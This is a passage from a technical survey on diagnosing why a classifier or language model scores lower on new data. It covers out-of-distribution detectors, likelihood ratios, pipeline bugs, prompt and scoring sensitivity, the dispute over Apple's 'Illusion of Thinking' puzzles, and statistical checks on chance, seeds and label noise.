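Li and colleagues argue that confidence can fail as a detector because it measures how sure the classifier is of its label, not whether the text came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews will be unsure how to label one that praises the acting and condemns the script, even if it comes from the training site, but will have little doubt about a restaurant review that begins "Absolutely terrible."

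They make the same objection to scores based on a model's internal features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label. Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs unless those features also help it tell the labels apart. In their image experiments, larger models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

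Their language experiment used BART, a language model trained on MNLI, where it reached 96.3 percent accuracy. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of MNLI texts as in-distribution, then counted how many texts from other datasets it also accepted. It accepted more than 95 percent of texts from SNLI and more than 92 percent from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, so it did about as well as a detector that accepted 95 percent of all texts at random.

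Li and colleagues also point out a conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and handling them well. Developers usually want a model whose answers stay the same when only the style or subject changes, but the better they succeed, the less useful the model's confidence is for detecting such a change. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide which of the two they want. Someone investigating a performance drop also needs to know the reason for the errors, which neither kind of score provides.

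### Likelihood ratios

Perplexity has a defect of its own, which Zhang and Wischik demonstrate with single numbers instead of texts. Let the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *p* be its density. For numbers *X* from any source, the average log density is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]=-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$$

The average of *X*² is 1 for the training data but only ε² for another source with the same mean and a tiny variance ε², so the new data are more probable under *p* than the training data are. Similarly, text from a site full of stock phrases such as "great film, great cast" can have a lower perplexity than the film reviews a model was trained on. The failures on repetitive text are a real example of this.

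The remedy is to compare two explanations of a text. If *p*<sub>in</sub> is the familiar distribution and *p*<sub>out</sub> the other one, the likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LR}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A theorem by Neyman and Pearson states that, among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the test based on this ratio misses the fewest out-of-distribution texts. The ratio also gives the probability that a text comes from the other source, once someone has estimated the share α of texts that do:

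$$P(\text{out}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\,\text{LR}(x)}}$$

If one text in ten comes from the other source, a ratio of 9 makes the two origins equally likely. Zhang and Wischik conclude that the ratio is the principled method rather than an ad hoc fix. In their view, using plain likelihood is already using a ratio, but with the poor assumption that *p*<sub>out</sub> is the same for every possible input. For text, that means expecting the other source to produce random strings of characters.

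*p*<sub>out</sub> is usually unknown. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) substitutes a general language model, on the grounds that unfamiliar text will at least be human language. For *p*<sub>in</sub> it uses the same model after further training on the in-distribution texts. With 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, as the familiar data and SST-2 as the unfamiliar, plain likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.8 out of 100, and the ratio reached 100. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the ratio's benefit. The likelihoods were not averaged over tokens, and SST-2 consists of short sentences, so length probably explains much of why plain likelihood ranked the texts in reverse. On the longer IMDB reviews, plain likelihood scored 75.5 and the ratio again scored 100.

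Li and colleagues derive the same ratio but regard the missing *p*<sub>out</sub> as a basic limitation, because nobody knows where the next unfamiliar text will come from. This objection is weaker when the goal is to explain a known drop. A team with 1,000 restaurant reviews can train one language model on those and another on film reviews, then compute the ratio. The team will then know which source each review resembles, but not whether the resemblance affects the classifier.

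Sometimes an error is clearly connected to a specific difference between a text and the training data. Zhang and colleagues asked a model specialized in mathematics whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. The question required no arithmetic, but the model divided 30 states by 50, got 60 percent, multiplied back and answered 30. The likelihood ratio is a poor guide for such short questions, so they computed it for the question and the model's answer together, which detected unsuitable questions more consistently.

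### When the training data are vast or secret

These methods assume that someone can describe the training data. That is easy for a classifier trained on film reviews but harder for a large language model, which has learned from a large part of the public web and then from several rounds of further training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that such breadth makes many subjects "less exotic" to a model. A model can also seem robust only because a benchmark resembles its training data, and then fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

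For language models, the same work counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution, along with the texts. This is partly justified, because a model may give the same answer to two graders and pass only one of them. But it makes the term even less informative for diagnosis. A script that rejects "Yes." because it expects "yes" would count as distribution shift, even though no text has changed and a developer could fix the script in minutes.

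Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, observe that the boundary of the familiar distribution has become "blurry" for large language models, and define it by the job a provider has given the model rather than by its training data. A cooking question is out of scope for a banking assistant. This definition is useful for rerouting requests, but it doesn't explain errors, because the underlying model may know a great deal about cooking. Their detector, which follows activity through the model's layers, was competitive with the likelihood ratio on several datasets. With the smaller of their two models, it did much worse on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined types of request.

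*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, tries to extend the original meaning of out-of-distribution to models whose training data are secret. It measures how open models perform on data outside their training distribution, then checks whether closed models show a similar drop in performance on the same data. The paper states that it does not define out-of-distribution by this drop. But for a closed model, the drop is the main evidence that the data are out-of-distribution, so using that label to explain the drop is circular.

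### Perplexity as a stand-in for distance

If a large language model is a reasonable model of its training data, it should assign low probability to texts unlike those data, so its perplexity on a text may also indicate distance, even when the data are secret. (Low perplexity can also mean that the text was in the training data, which is leakage.) Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this assumption on OLMo, a family of models whose training collection, Dolma, is public.

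One study made several altered versions of a dataset of simple true and false statements, for example with typing errors or unusual word order. For every run of six consecutive tokens in a statement, it counted how often the run occurs in Dolma, then averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Versions with higher counts tended to have lower average perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69. This gives only limited support for using perplexity as a stand-in for distance from the training data, because the correlation rests on 12 versions of one dataset and leaves about half of the variation in perplexity unexplained. The correlation is also between averages over whole versions, so it doesn't show that perplexity can measure how far an individual statement lies from the training data.

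Haller and colleagues then used perplexity to study how firmly models represent facts. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They trained a separate probe for each altered version of the statements, so that a poor result would not merely reflect the probe's unfamiliarity with the alteration. They also asked the models directly whether statements were correct. On the original statements, every method reached an AUROC of at least 96 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The methods became worse at separating true statements from false ones as perplexity rose, and the same happened on three other datasets.

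They conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training data. Several of their own results complicate this:

- Translation into French or Spanish hardly changed perplexity, yet it damaged separation more than the alterations that raised perplexity did.
- Topics with low perplexity were not reliably sturdier. Separation deteriorated sharply for high school US history, which had low perplexity, but held up better for electrical engineering, which had high perplexity.
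- For Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, the decline was no larger than its stated margin of error on any of the four datasets.

Some alterations also make a statement harder for anyone to read, such as adding a punctuation mark after every fifth character, and a typing error can destroy the one word that determines whether the statement is true. A worse result on the altered text may therefore reflect lost information as well as distance from the training data. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural, and say that reliable paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically.

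### Models trained from scratch

When a large model's training data are unavailable, researchers can train a small model on data they control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so any typo would be new to the model. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 percent more of the model's internal features became active than on clean text.

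Suresh and colleagues then added typing errors to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5 percent of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent, and to 68.8 percent when three quarters of the words had errors. The researchers describe these inputs as out-of-distribution too, but the argument from TinyStories doesn't apply, because the web is full of typing errors. The losses were also far from proportional to the number of errors, with more than half of GPT-4o mini's loss appearing at 5 percent.

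The most ambitious study of this type is by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. Chain-of-thought reasoning means that a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers propose that it works only near the training distribution, and they define distance as the total variation between the two distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set *A* of texts and labels:

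$$\Delta=\sup_{A}\,|P_{\text{train}}(A)-P_{\text{test}}(A)|$$

If 70 percent of reviews are short in one source and 10 percent in another, and the sources are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.6. From this definition they derive a limit on the expected error for new data. With a penalty of at most *B* and *n* training items, they state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\hat{R}_{\text{train}}+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

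The limit gives only the worst-case error rate. At a distance of 0.6, it allows any error rate up to 100 percent, but in the earlier example of short and long reviews, performance fell by only 6 points with the same change in length. The last term is also valid only if the model is independent of the *n* items, which is not true of a model trained on them.

In the experiments, the researchers replace total variation with separate measures for task, length and format. For task, they count how many letters, operations and combinations of operations are new. For format, they compare numerical representations of the prompts. They derive the length measure from the additional error at the new length, so using it to explain that error would be circular.

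The tasks consist of operations on strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. A model learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string. It got the whole chain right every time on combinations it had seen in training. On new combinations of operations it had seen, it succeeded 0.01 percent of the time, and it always failed when an operation was new. A model trained only on strings of four letters failed on every string of three or five.

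The written steps were often inconsistent with the answers. On one new combination, the intermediate steps were always right, but the final answers were almost always wrong. On another, the model applied the two operations in the familiar order instead of the requested one, and still got every answer right because the order doesn't affect the result.

A model that has never seen the symbol for an operation can't know what it means, and neither could a person, so a score of zero was certain. New combinations of known operations are a fairer test, and the model's failure on them is strong evidence that its skill is narrow. The model learned the missing operations quickly with further training in which only about 0.015 percent of the data showed them. Adding the missing data made the failure disappear, which is better evidence of a cause than any measurement of distance.

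In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke disputes how far the result extends to large models, objecting that the model tested had only about 600,000 parameters and that applying a fixed sequence of operations is computation rather than reasoning. Goedecke argues that reasoning involves choosing among approaches and abandoning wrong ones, which models do in natural language with phrases such as "wait". Goedecke adds that the study didn't test people, who also do worse outside their field.

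The study's later version partly addresses the point about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and further trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter tasks. On new combinations of known operations, these two got 8.52 and 0.01 percent of the chains right. The researchers concede that their letter strings may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure the distance between a test question and a commercial model's secret training data. For the two existing models, they know only what was new relative to the letter tasks. Intensive training on one narrow format may also have suppressed the models' more general skills.

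## Checking the code, the prompts and the scoring

Measuring how much restaurant reviews differ from film reviews is wasted effort if a script cut the restaurant reviews short or misread the classifier's answers. A team can find most of these faults by rerunning the old test set, reading failures by hand and rescoring the answers.

### Running the old test set again

The film review classifier scored 92 percent on its own test set and 80 percent on restaurant reviews. The second score often comes from a new pipeline, the chain of programs that loads the texts, passes them to the model and scores its answers. Either the new reviews or the new pipeline could then explain the drop. To tell them apart, the team runs the film reviews through the new pipeline. If the classifier scores about 80 percent on them, the pipeline alone could account for the drop.

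A score of 92 makes a fault in the new pipeline less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose the new pipeline cuts every text after 200 words. The film reviews are all shorter than that, so they still score 92, but many restaurant reviews are longer and lose text. The team should therefore also run the restaurant reviews through the old pipeline. If they score 89 there, the new pipeline caused nine of the 12 points lost, and only three remain to explain.

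With 1,000 restaurant reviews, an accuracy of 80 percent leaves 200 failures. Reading fifty of them, picked at random, is enough to find any common fault. If a fault causes one failure in ten, the chance that none of the fifty shows it is about 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or half a percent. If it causes one in twenty, the chance is 8 percent. Whoever reads them needs to see exactly what the model received and returned, because a truncated review looks complete in the original file. (The fifty failures may also include wrong labels, which are a separate problem.)

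The table lists the faults in the order they arise, from the choice of model to the scoring. Impossible items come last because showing that a problem has no solution can take real work.

| Fault | How it shows | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model version | Answers to old prompts differ from the stored ones | Compare version names and resend some old prompts |
| Different tokenization or preprocessing | Errors cluster in texts with capitals, accents or emoji | Turn the tokens back into text and compare it with the original |
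| Truncated input | Accuracy falls sharply above a certain length | Print the last words the model received |
| Changed prompt format | The score moves when only the wording or layout does | Run the new data with the old prompt |
| Output limit | Answers stop in mid-sentence | Count the unfinished answers, then raise the limit |
| Scorer that rejects correct answers | Right answers turn up among the recorded failures | Score the same answers by a second method |
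| Impossible test items | Every model fails the same items | Solve them by hand or with a conventional program |

### The model and the text it receives

Some of these faults look like a distribution shift. Suppose developers trained the classifier on lowercase text, and the new pipeline doesn't convert capitals to lowercase. "TERRIBLE" may then reach the model as unfamiliar fragments. Perplexity will be high and accuracy low, although the restaurant reviewers wrote nothing unusual.

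Bugs are common in language model software, but how often they lower a score is less clear. *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found* (2022) identified 984 bugs in 954 reported issues with programs that reuse pretrained language models. Initialization and memory bugs were more common than in other deep learning software, because the models are larger. But a program that runs out of memory usually stops without producing a score. *The Challenge of Reproducible ML* (Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam, 2021) studied bugs inside PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and found no evidence in a limited dataset that these bugs affected the performance of trained models. That is some reason to check the team's own scripts before the library.

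A team that uses a commercial model over the internet also depends on code it can't inspect. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), a bug lowered the quality of some Claude Sonnet 4 answers between August 5 and September 4, 2025, with a larger effect from August 29. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic later identified a routing error, corrupted output from misconfigured servers and a fault introduced by a compiler. The routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

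Suppose a team had scored 92 percent with Sonnet 4 on film reviews in July, then tested it on restaurant reviews during that hour. If every affected request had returned a wrong answer, the routing error would have lowered the second score by about 15 points. The actual drop would probably have been much smaller, since a degraded answer can still be right, but the team couldn't have ruled out a serving fault without resending some of the July prompts.

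The model itself can work properly while the software around it doesn't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium.
- From March 26, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Users noticed forgetfulness and repetition.
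- On April 16, a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

The company's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss from the length instruction, but two models later did 3 percent worse on one evaluation in a broader set. A clean rerun therefore rules out only the faults that the test set can trigger. For example, a test that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger the bug in idle sessions.

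### Prompt format and rigid scoring

Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. Elangovan and colleagues cite work by Gan and Mori (2023) and by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which accuracy varied by more than 25 points when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't affect its meaning. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-13B. If a team rewrote its prompt for the restaurant reviews, a 12-point drop could come from the prompt alone.

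Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the prompt and compared two ways of scoring. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores what it writes. In the other, a second language model received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

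On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, conventional scoring gave Google's Gemma-2 between 25 and 90 percent depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. With the judge, the average was 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, and it is hard to believe that a model able to answer nine questions in ten loses that ability because the layout changed. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable with the judge. The average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 if the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

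Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this better for ARC-Challenge than for GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human readers also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each set under 12 prompts. The verdict was the same under all 12 prompts for 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions, compared with only 52 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions. The prompt still affected which questions the model got right, even though its average score was fairly stable. The multiple-choice comparison also changed both the output being scored and the scoring method, because the judge scored written answers while the conventional method used only probabilities.

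The second scorer doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer simplifies expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it can accept 0.5 for 1/2. The rank correlation on MATH was 0.96 with either method.

Model judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models differently worded but equivalent instructions for judging answers to ten questions, with 20 trials each. The majority verdict differed between the two wordings on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini. These judges had to say which response was better, which is harder than comparing a response with a known correct answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with one from another company, no model's average on ARC-Challenge changed by more than 0.8 points. A model judge is therefore a reasonable second scorer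 for tasks that have a reference answer.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits, scoring and impossible items all came up in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study. The study tested reasoning models, which developers train to use chain-of-thought reasoning, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

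The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model and puzzle size and kept those in the requested format. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which depended on the model. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly far below their output limit. The researchers conclude that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes.

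ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025) introduced the best-known reply as a comment by Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and "C. Opus", apparently Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The comment attributed the models' failures to limits on output length and objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. Later citations name Lawsen as the only author. Lawsen then said that the comment had been a joke, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's description of it as "obvious satire". The Decoder reports that it was full of errors. Researchers can still check both objections, since neither depends on Lawsen's intentions.

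### Did the output limit cause the collapse?

The objection about length depends on what the models had to write. If a move takes about ten tokens, a list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens and one for 12 disks about 41,000. Both fit within the 64,000 tokens the researchers allowed, but a list for 13 disks, at about 82,000, does not. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) instead assumes that the model must rewrite the full sequence at every step. Eight disks would then take over 300,000 tokens, and the limit alone would explain the collapse. But in its prompt, Apple asks for a complete list for each solution the model considers, not for each move.

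In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the tests with more than 12 disks and replied that the collapse begins at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the models could have run out of space.

A model could still make an early error because it didn't try to work through the moves. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who interprets the shorter reasoning as models "recognizing their limitations and seeking alternatives". Chan points out that models can write a program that solves the puzzle instantly. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the solution programs are probably in the training data, so writing one would reveal little about reasoning. They disagree about which ability the score should measure, so changing the output limit can't settle the question.

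Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the output limit can't be the main cause of failure at that size. When two copies of the model took turns, trouble started at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

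The scoring rule does explain part of the steepness. One wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so if a model errs on each move with probability ε, its chance of solving the puzzle is

$$P(\text{solved})=(1-\varepsilon)^{2^n-1}$$

A model that gets 1 percent of moves wrong solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks 73 percent of the time, with eight disks 8 percent of the time, and with ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Its accuracy falls even though it is just as reliable on each move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes the same point about models that must get every step right.

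But accumulating errors explain only part of the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. Even if it solved only 95 percent of those puzzles, the same error rate per move would mean solving 66 percent with eight disks. Nearly all the eight-disk solutions in the model's reasoning were wrong, so the individual moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

The exact point of collapse is less informative, because it also depends on how the researchers ran the model. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and Shojaee and colleagues turned this off for one model, DeepSeek-R1, to test whether randomness caused the failures. The model still collapsed, but in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, it did so at 4 blocks instead of 30. A team comparing scores from different settings could easily mistake such a change for an effect of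 the puzzles.

### Puzzles with no solution

The other objection was correct. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite the condition for a solution to exist:

$$k\ge 4\quad\text{or}\quad N\le 2k-1$$

Apple's researchers used a three-person boat (*k* = 3) for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Under the puzzle's condition, a boat that size can get at most five pairs across. Every puzzle with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and we can't conclude anything about the models from a score of zero on those puzzles.

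The revised Apple paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It explains that larger ones need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem, but doesn't call the original puzzles unsolvable. It also argues that the main finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. That is a valid defense of the result for those models, but not all reasoning models of 2025 failed this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs.

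Shojaee and colleagues also gave, in effect, an out-of-distribution explanation. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing, they suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and that models had rarely seen them in training. The rerun gives reason to doubt this. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst on the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, although that puzzle is presumably more common on the web.

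The structure of the puzzles is a better explanation. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, and this can be repeated until everyone is across. No actor is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The model only has to find a simple rule and repeat it, so its success with 100 pairs is weaker evidence of planning than the length of the solution suggests. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such rule works, and few sequences of moves lead to a solution.

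Later work on the Tower of Hanoi still finds errors in long solutions, but has also found ways to avoid them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses on nine types of puzzle, though its models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in Apple's study. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, by splitting up the task. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the optimal strategy in the prompt and asks for the resulting position after every move. This lets its scorer distinguish a wrong move from a correct move whose result the model recorded wrongly, which Apple's accuracy scores can't do.

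## Checking chance, labels and difficulty

Even when the code is correct, a classifier can score lower on restaurant reviews without being worse at reading them. The sample may happen to contain many hard reviews, annotators may have made more mistakes, or restaurant reviews may be harder for anyone to judge.

### Sampling error

If the test items are independent and the model gets a share *p̂* of *n* items right, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole population is

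$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Two separate test sets each contribute their own error, so the interval for the drop is wider than either:

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

| Items in each set | Score of 92 percent | Score of 88 percent | Drop of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ± 3.8 | ± 4.5 | ± 5.9 |
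| 5,000 | ± 0.8 | ± 0.9 | ± 1.2 |

With 200 items in each set, a four-point drop could easily be chance, but with 5,000 that is very unlikely. The drop from 92 to 80 percent would be clear even with 200 items, though its true size could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points. The intervals for two scores can overlap even when the drop is unlikely to be chance, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference. With 200 items, the intervals for 92 and 85 percent overlap, but the interval for the difference is 7 ± 6.2 points, which excludes zero.

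These formulas fail if the items are not independent. Suppose 200 reviews cover only 20 restaurants, and the classifier gets either all ten reviews of a restaurant right or all ten wrong. The sample then gives only as much information as 20 independent reviews, and the correct interval is about three times as wide. As with comparisons of many words, a team that tests 20 sources should expect about one "significant" difference by chance.

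Few published scores allow readers to make these checks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language model evaluations, describes error bars as "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. *evalci* (2026) presents software that computes them. In its reanalysis of a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

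### Models that differ only in the seed

A confidence interval describes one trained model, but training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, sets the initial values of new parts of the network and the order of the training examples. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, changing only these two things. On new MNLI sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

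The models differed far more on HANS, a challenge set for the same task. When the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. A team that trained only one model could have reported either a collapse or a moderate drop, and its MNLI score would not have predicted which. However, results were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS.

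Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in a 2-billion-parameter language model that transcribes speech. They adapted it six times to LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The share of words transcribed wrongly differed between runs by only 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the best LibriSpeech score did worst on Common Voice.

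Text models can vary this much even on a single benchmark. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a large language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range is about twice the 3.4-point sampling error they give for a benchmark of that size. The weakest run did not answer in the requested form on 41 percent of items, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. It also did much worse on logic questions. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognized from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model shifted toward answering "unknown". Kirouane and Petrocheilos regard this as a change in the model's default answer rather than in its ability.

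Some of the variation between runs comes from luck with particular test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ in quality.

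A significant result from one seed may also disappear with another. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), more training data seemed to reduce errors, and the confidence interval for one step excluded zero, but the averages over three new seeds were practically the same for every amount of data.

Repeating only the last stage of training can miss much of the variation between runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on relations between cities, such as distances, and then taught them to compute angles. In each angle example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy was 89 percent on new examples of this kind, but accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent on examples that mixed the two groups, and the pretraining seed mattered much more than the seed used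 for the angle task. The task is artificial, and pretraining is often more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, describes language modeling as largely stable, with some exceptions.

For a team with one finished classifier, none of this makes a drop on restaurant reviews less real. But suppose the same film reviews produce a classifier that loses 2 points on restaurant reviews with one seed and 15 with another. The difference between the two kinds of text is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself explain the size of the drop. The team should calculate the drop separately for each run. If the drops have a standard deviation σ, the number of runs needed to detect a true average drop of Δ points with 90 percent probability is roughly

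$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If σ is 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, detecting a four-point drop would take about 13 runs. That many runs is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large model.

### Wrong labels and changed rules

Suppose the classifier judges 92 percent of both film and restaurant reviews correctly, but annotators gave 10 percent of the restaurant reviews the wrong label at random. With two labels, the classifier's answer matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong:

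$$0.92\times 0.90+0.08\times 0.10=0.836$$

Its score falls by 8.4 points although its judgment is equally good on both sets.

A changed guideline, such as a different rule for three-star reviews, can have the same effect. If 10 percent of the restaurant reviews have three stars and the classifier applies the film site's rule with 92 percent accuracy, it again scores 83.6 percent. In this case the failures are mostly three-star reviews, whereas failures from random label errors are scattered. Relabeling both sets under one rule removes the drop caused by the changed guideline.

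Conflicting labels for the same text are direct evidence of noise. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) examined Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Of the 219 test prompts that also appeared in the training data, 34 had a different label there. A classifier that always gives the same prompt the same answer can't match both labels.

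Items that every model gets wrong are another good place to look for label errors. All 100 models trained by McCoy and colleagues failed on the same 526 of 9,815 MNLI items, and some of those items are arguably mislabeled. In one item, the second sentence attributes a figure to a report that the first sentence never mentions, but the second is officially labeled as following from the first.

Datasets for the same task may also have different labels, as SNLI and RTE do. RTE has a single label, "does not follow", for the pairs that SNLI divides into "contradicts" and "neither". A model that often confuses these two SNLI labels loses points on SNLI but not on RTE. Random guessing also scores about 33 percent with three equally common labels but 50 percent with two. Comparing scores on the two datasets therefore requires first merging SNLI's "contradicts" and "neither" into one label.

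Even then, the method of merging labels matters. If a model gives "follows" a probability of 0.40, "neither" 0.35 and "contradicts" 0.25, its top answer is "follows". Adding the last two probabilities gives "does not follow" 0.60 and reverses the answer. McCoy and colleagues merged the model's final answers, which would keep "follows" here. Either method is defensible, but switching between them across datasets can create a performance drop.

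### Out-of-distribution documents that belonged to the collection

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, budget and resume. Its makers never published definitions of the categories. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions based on what each category contained, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. About 10.5 percent of the labels were faulty: 5.17 percent of all pages fitted no category, 3.84 percent belonged in a different one, and 1.49 percent fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5 percent for pages labeled as resumes to 31.3 percent for those labeled as letters, many of which were memos.

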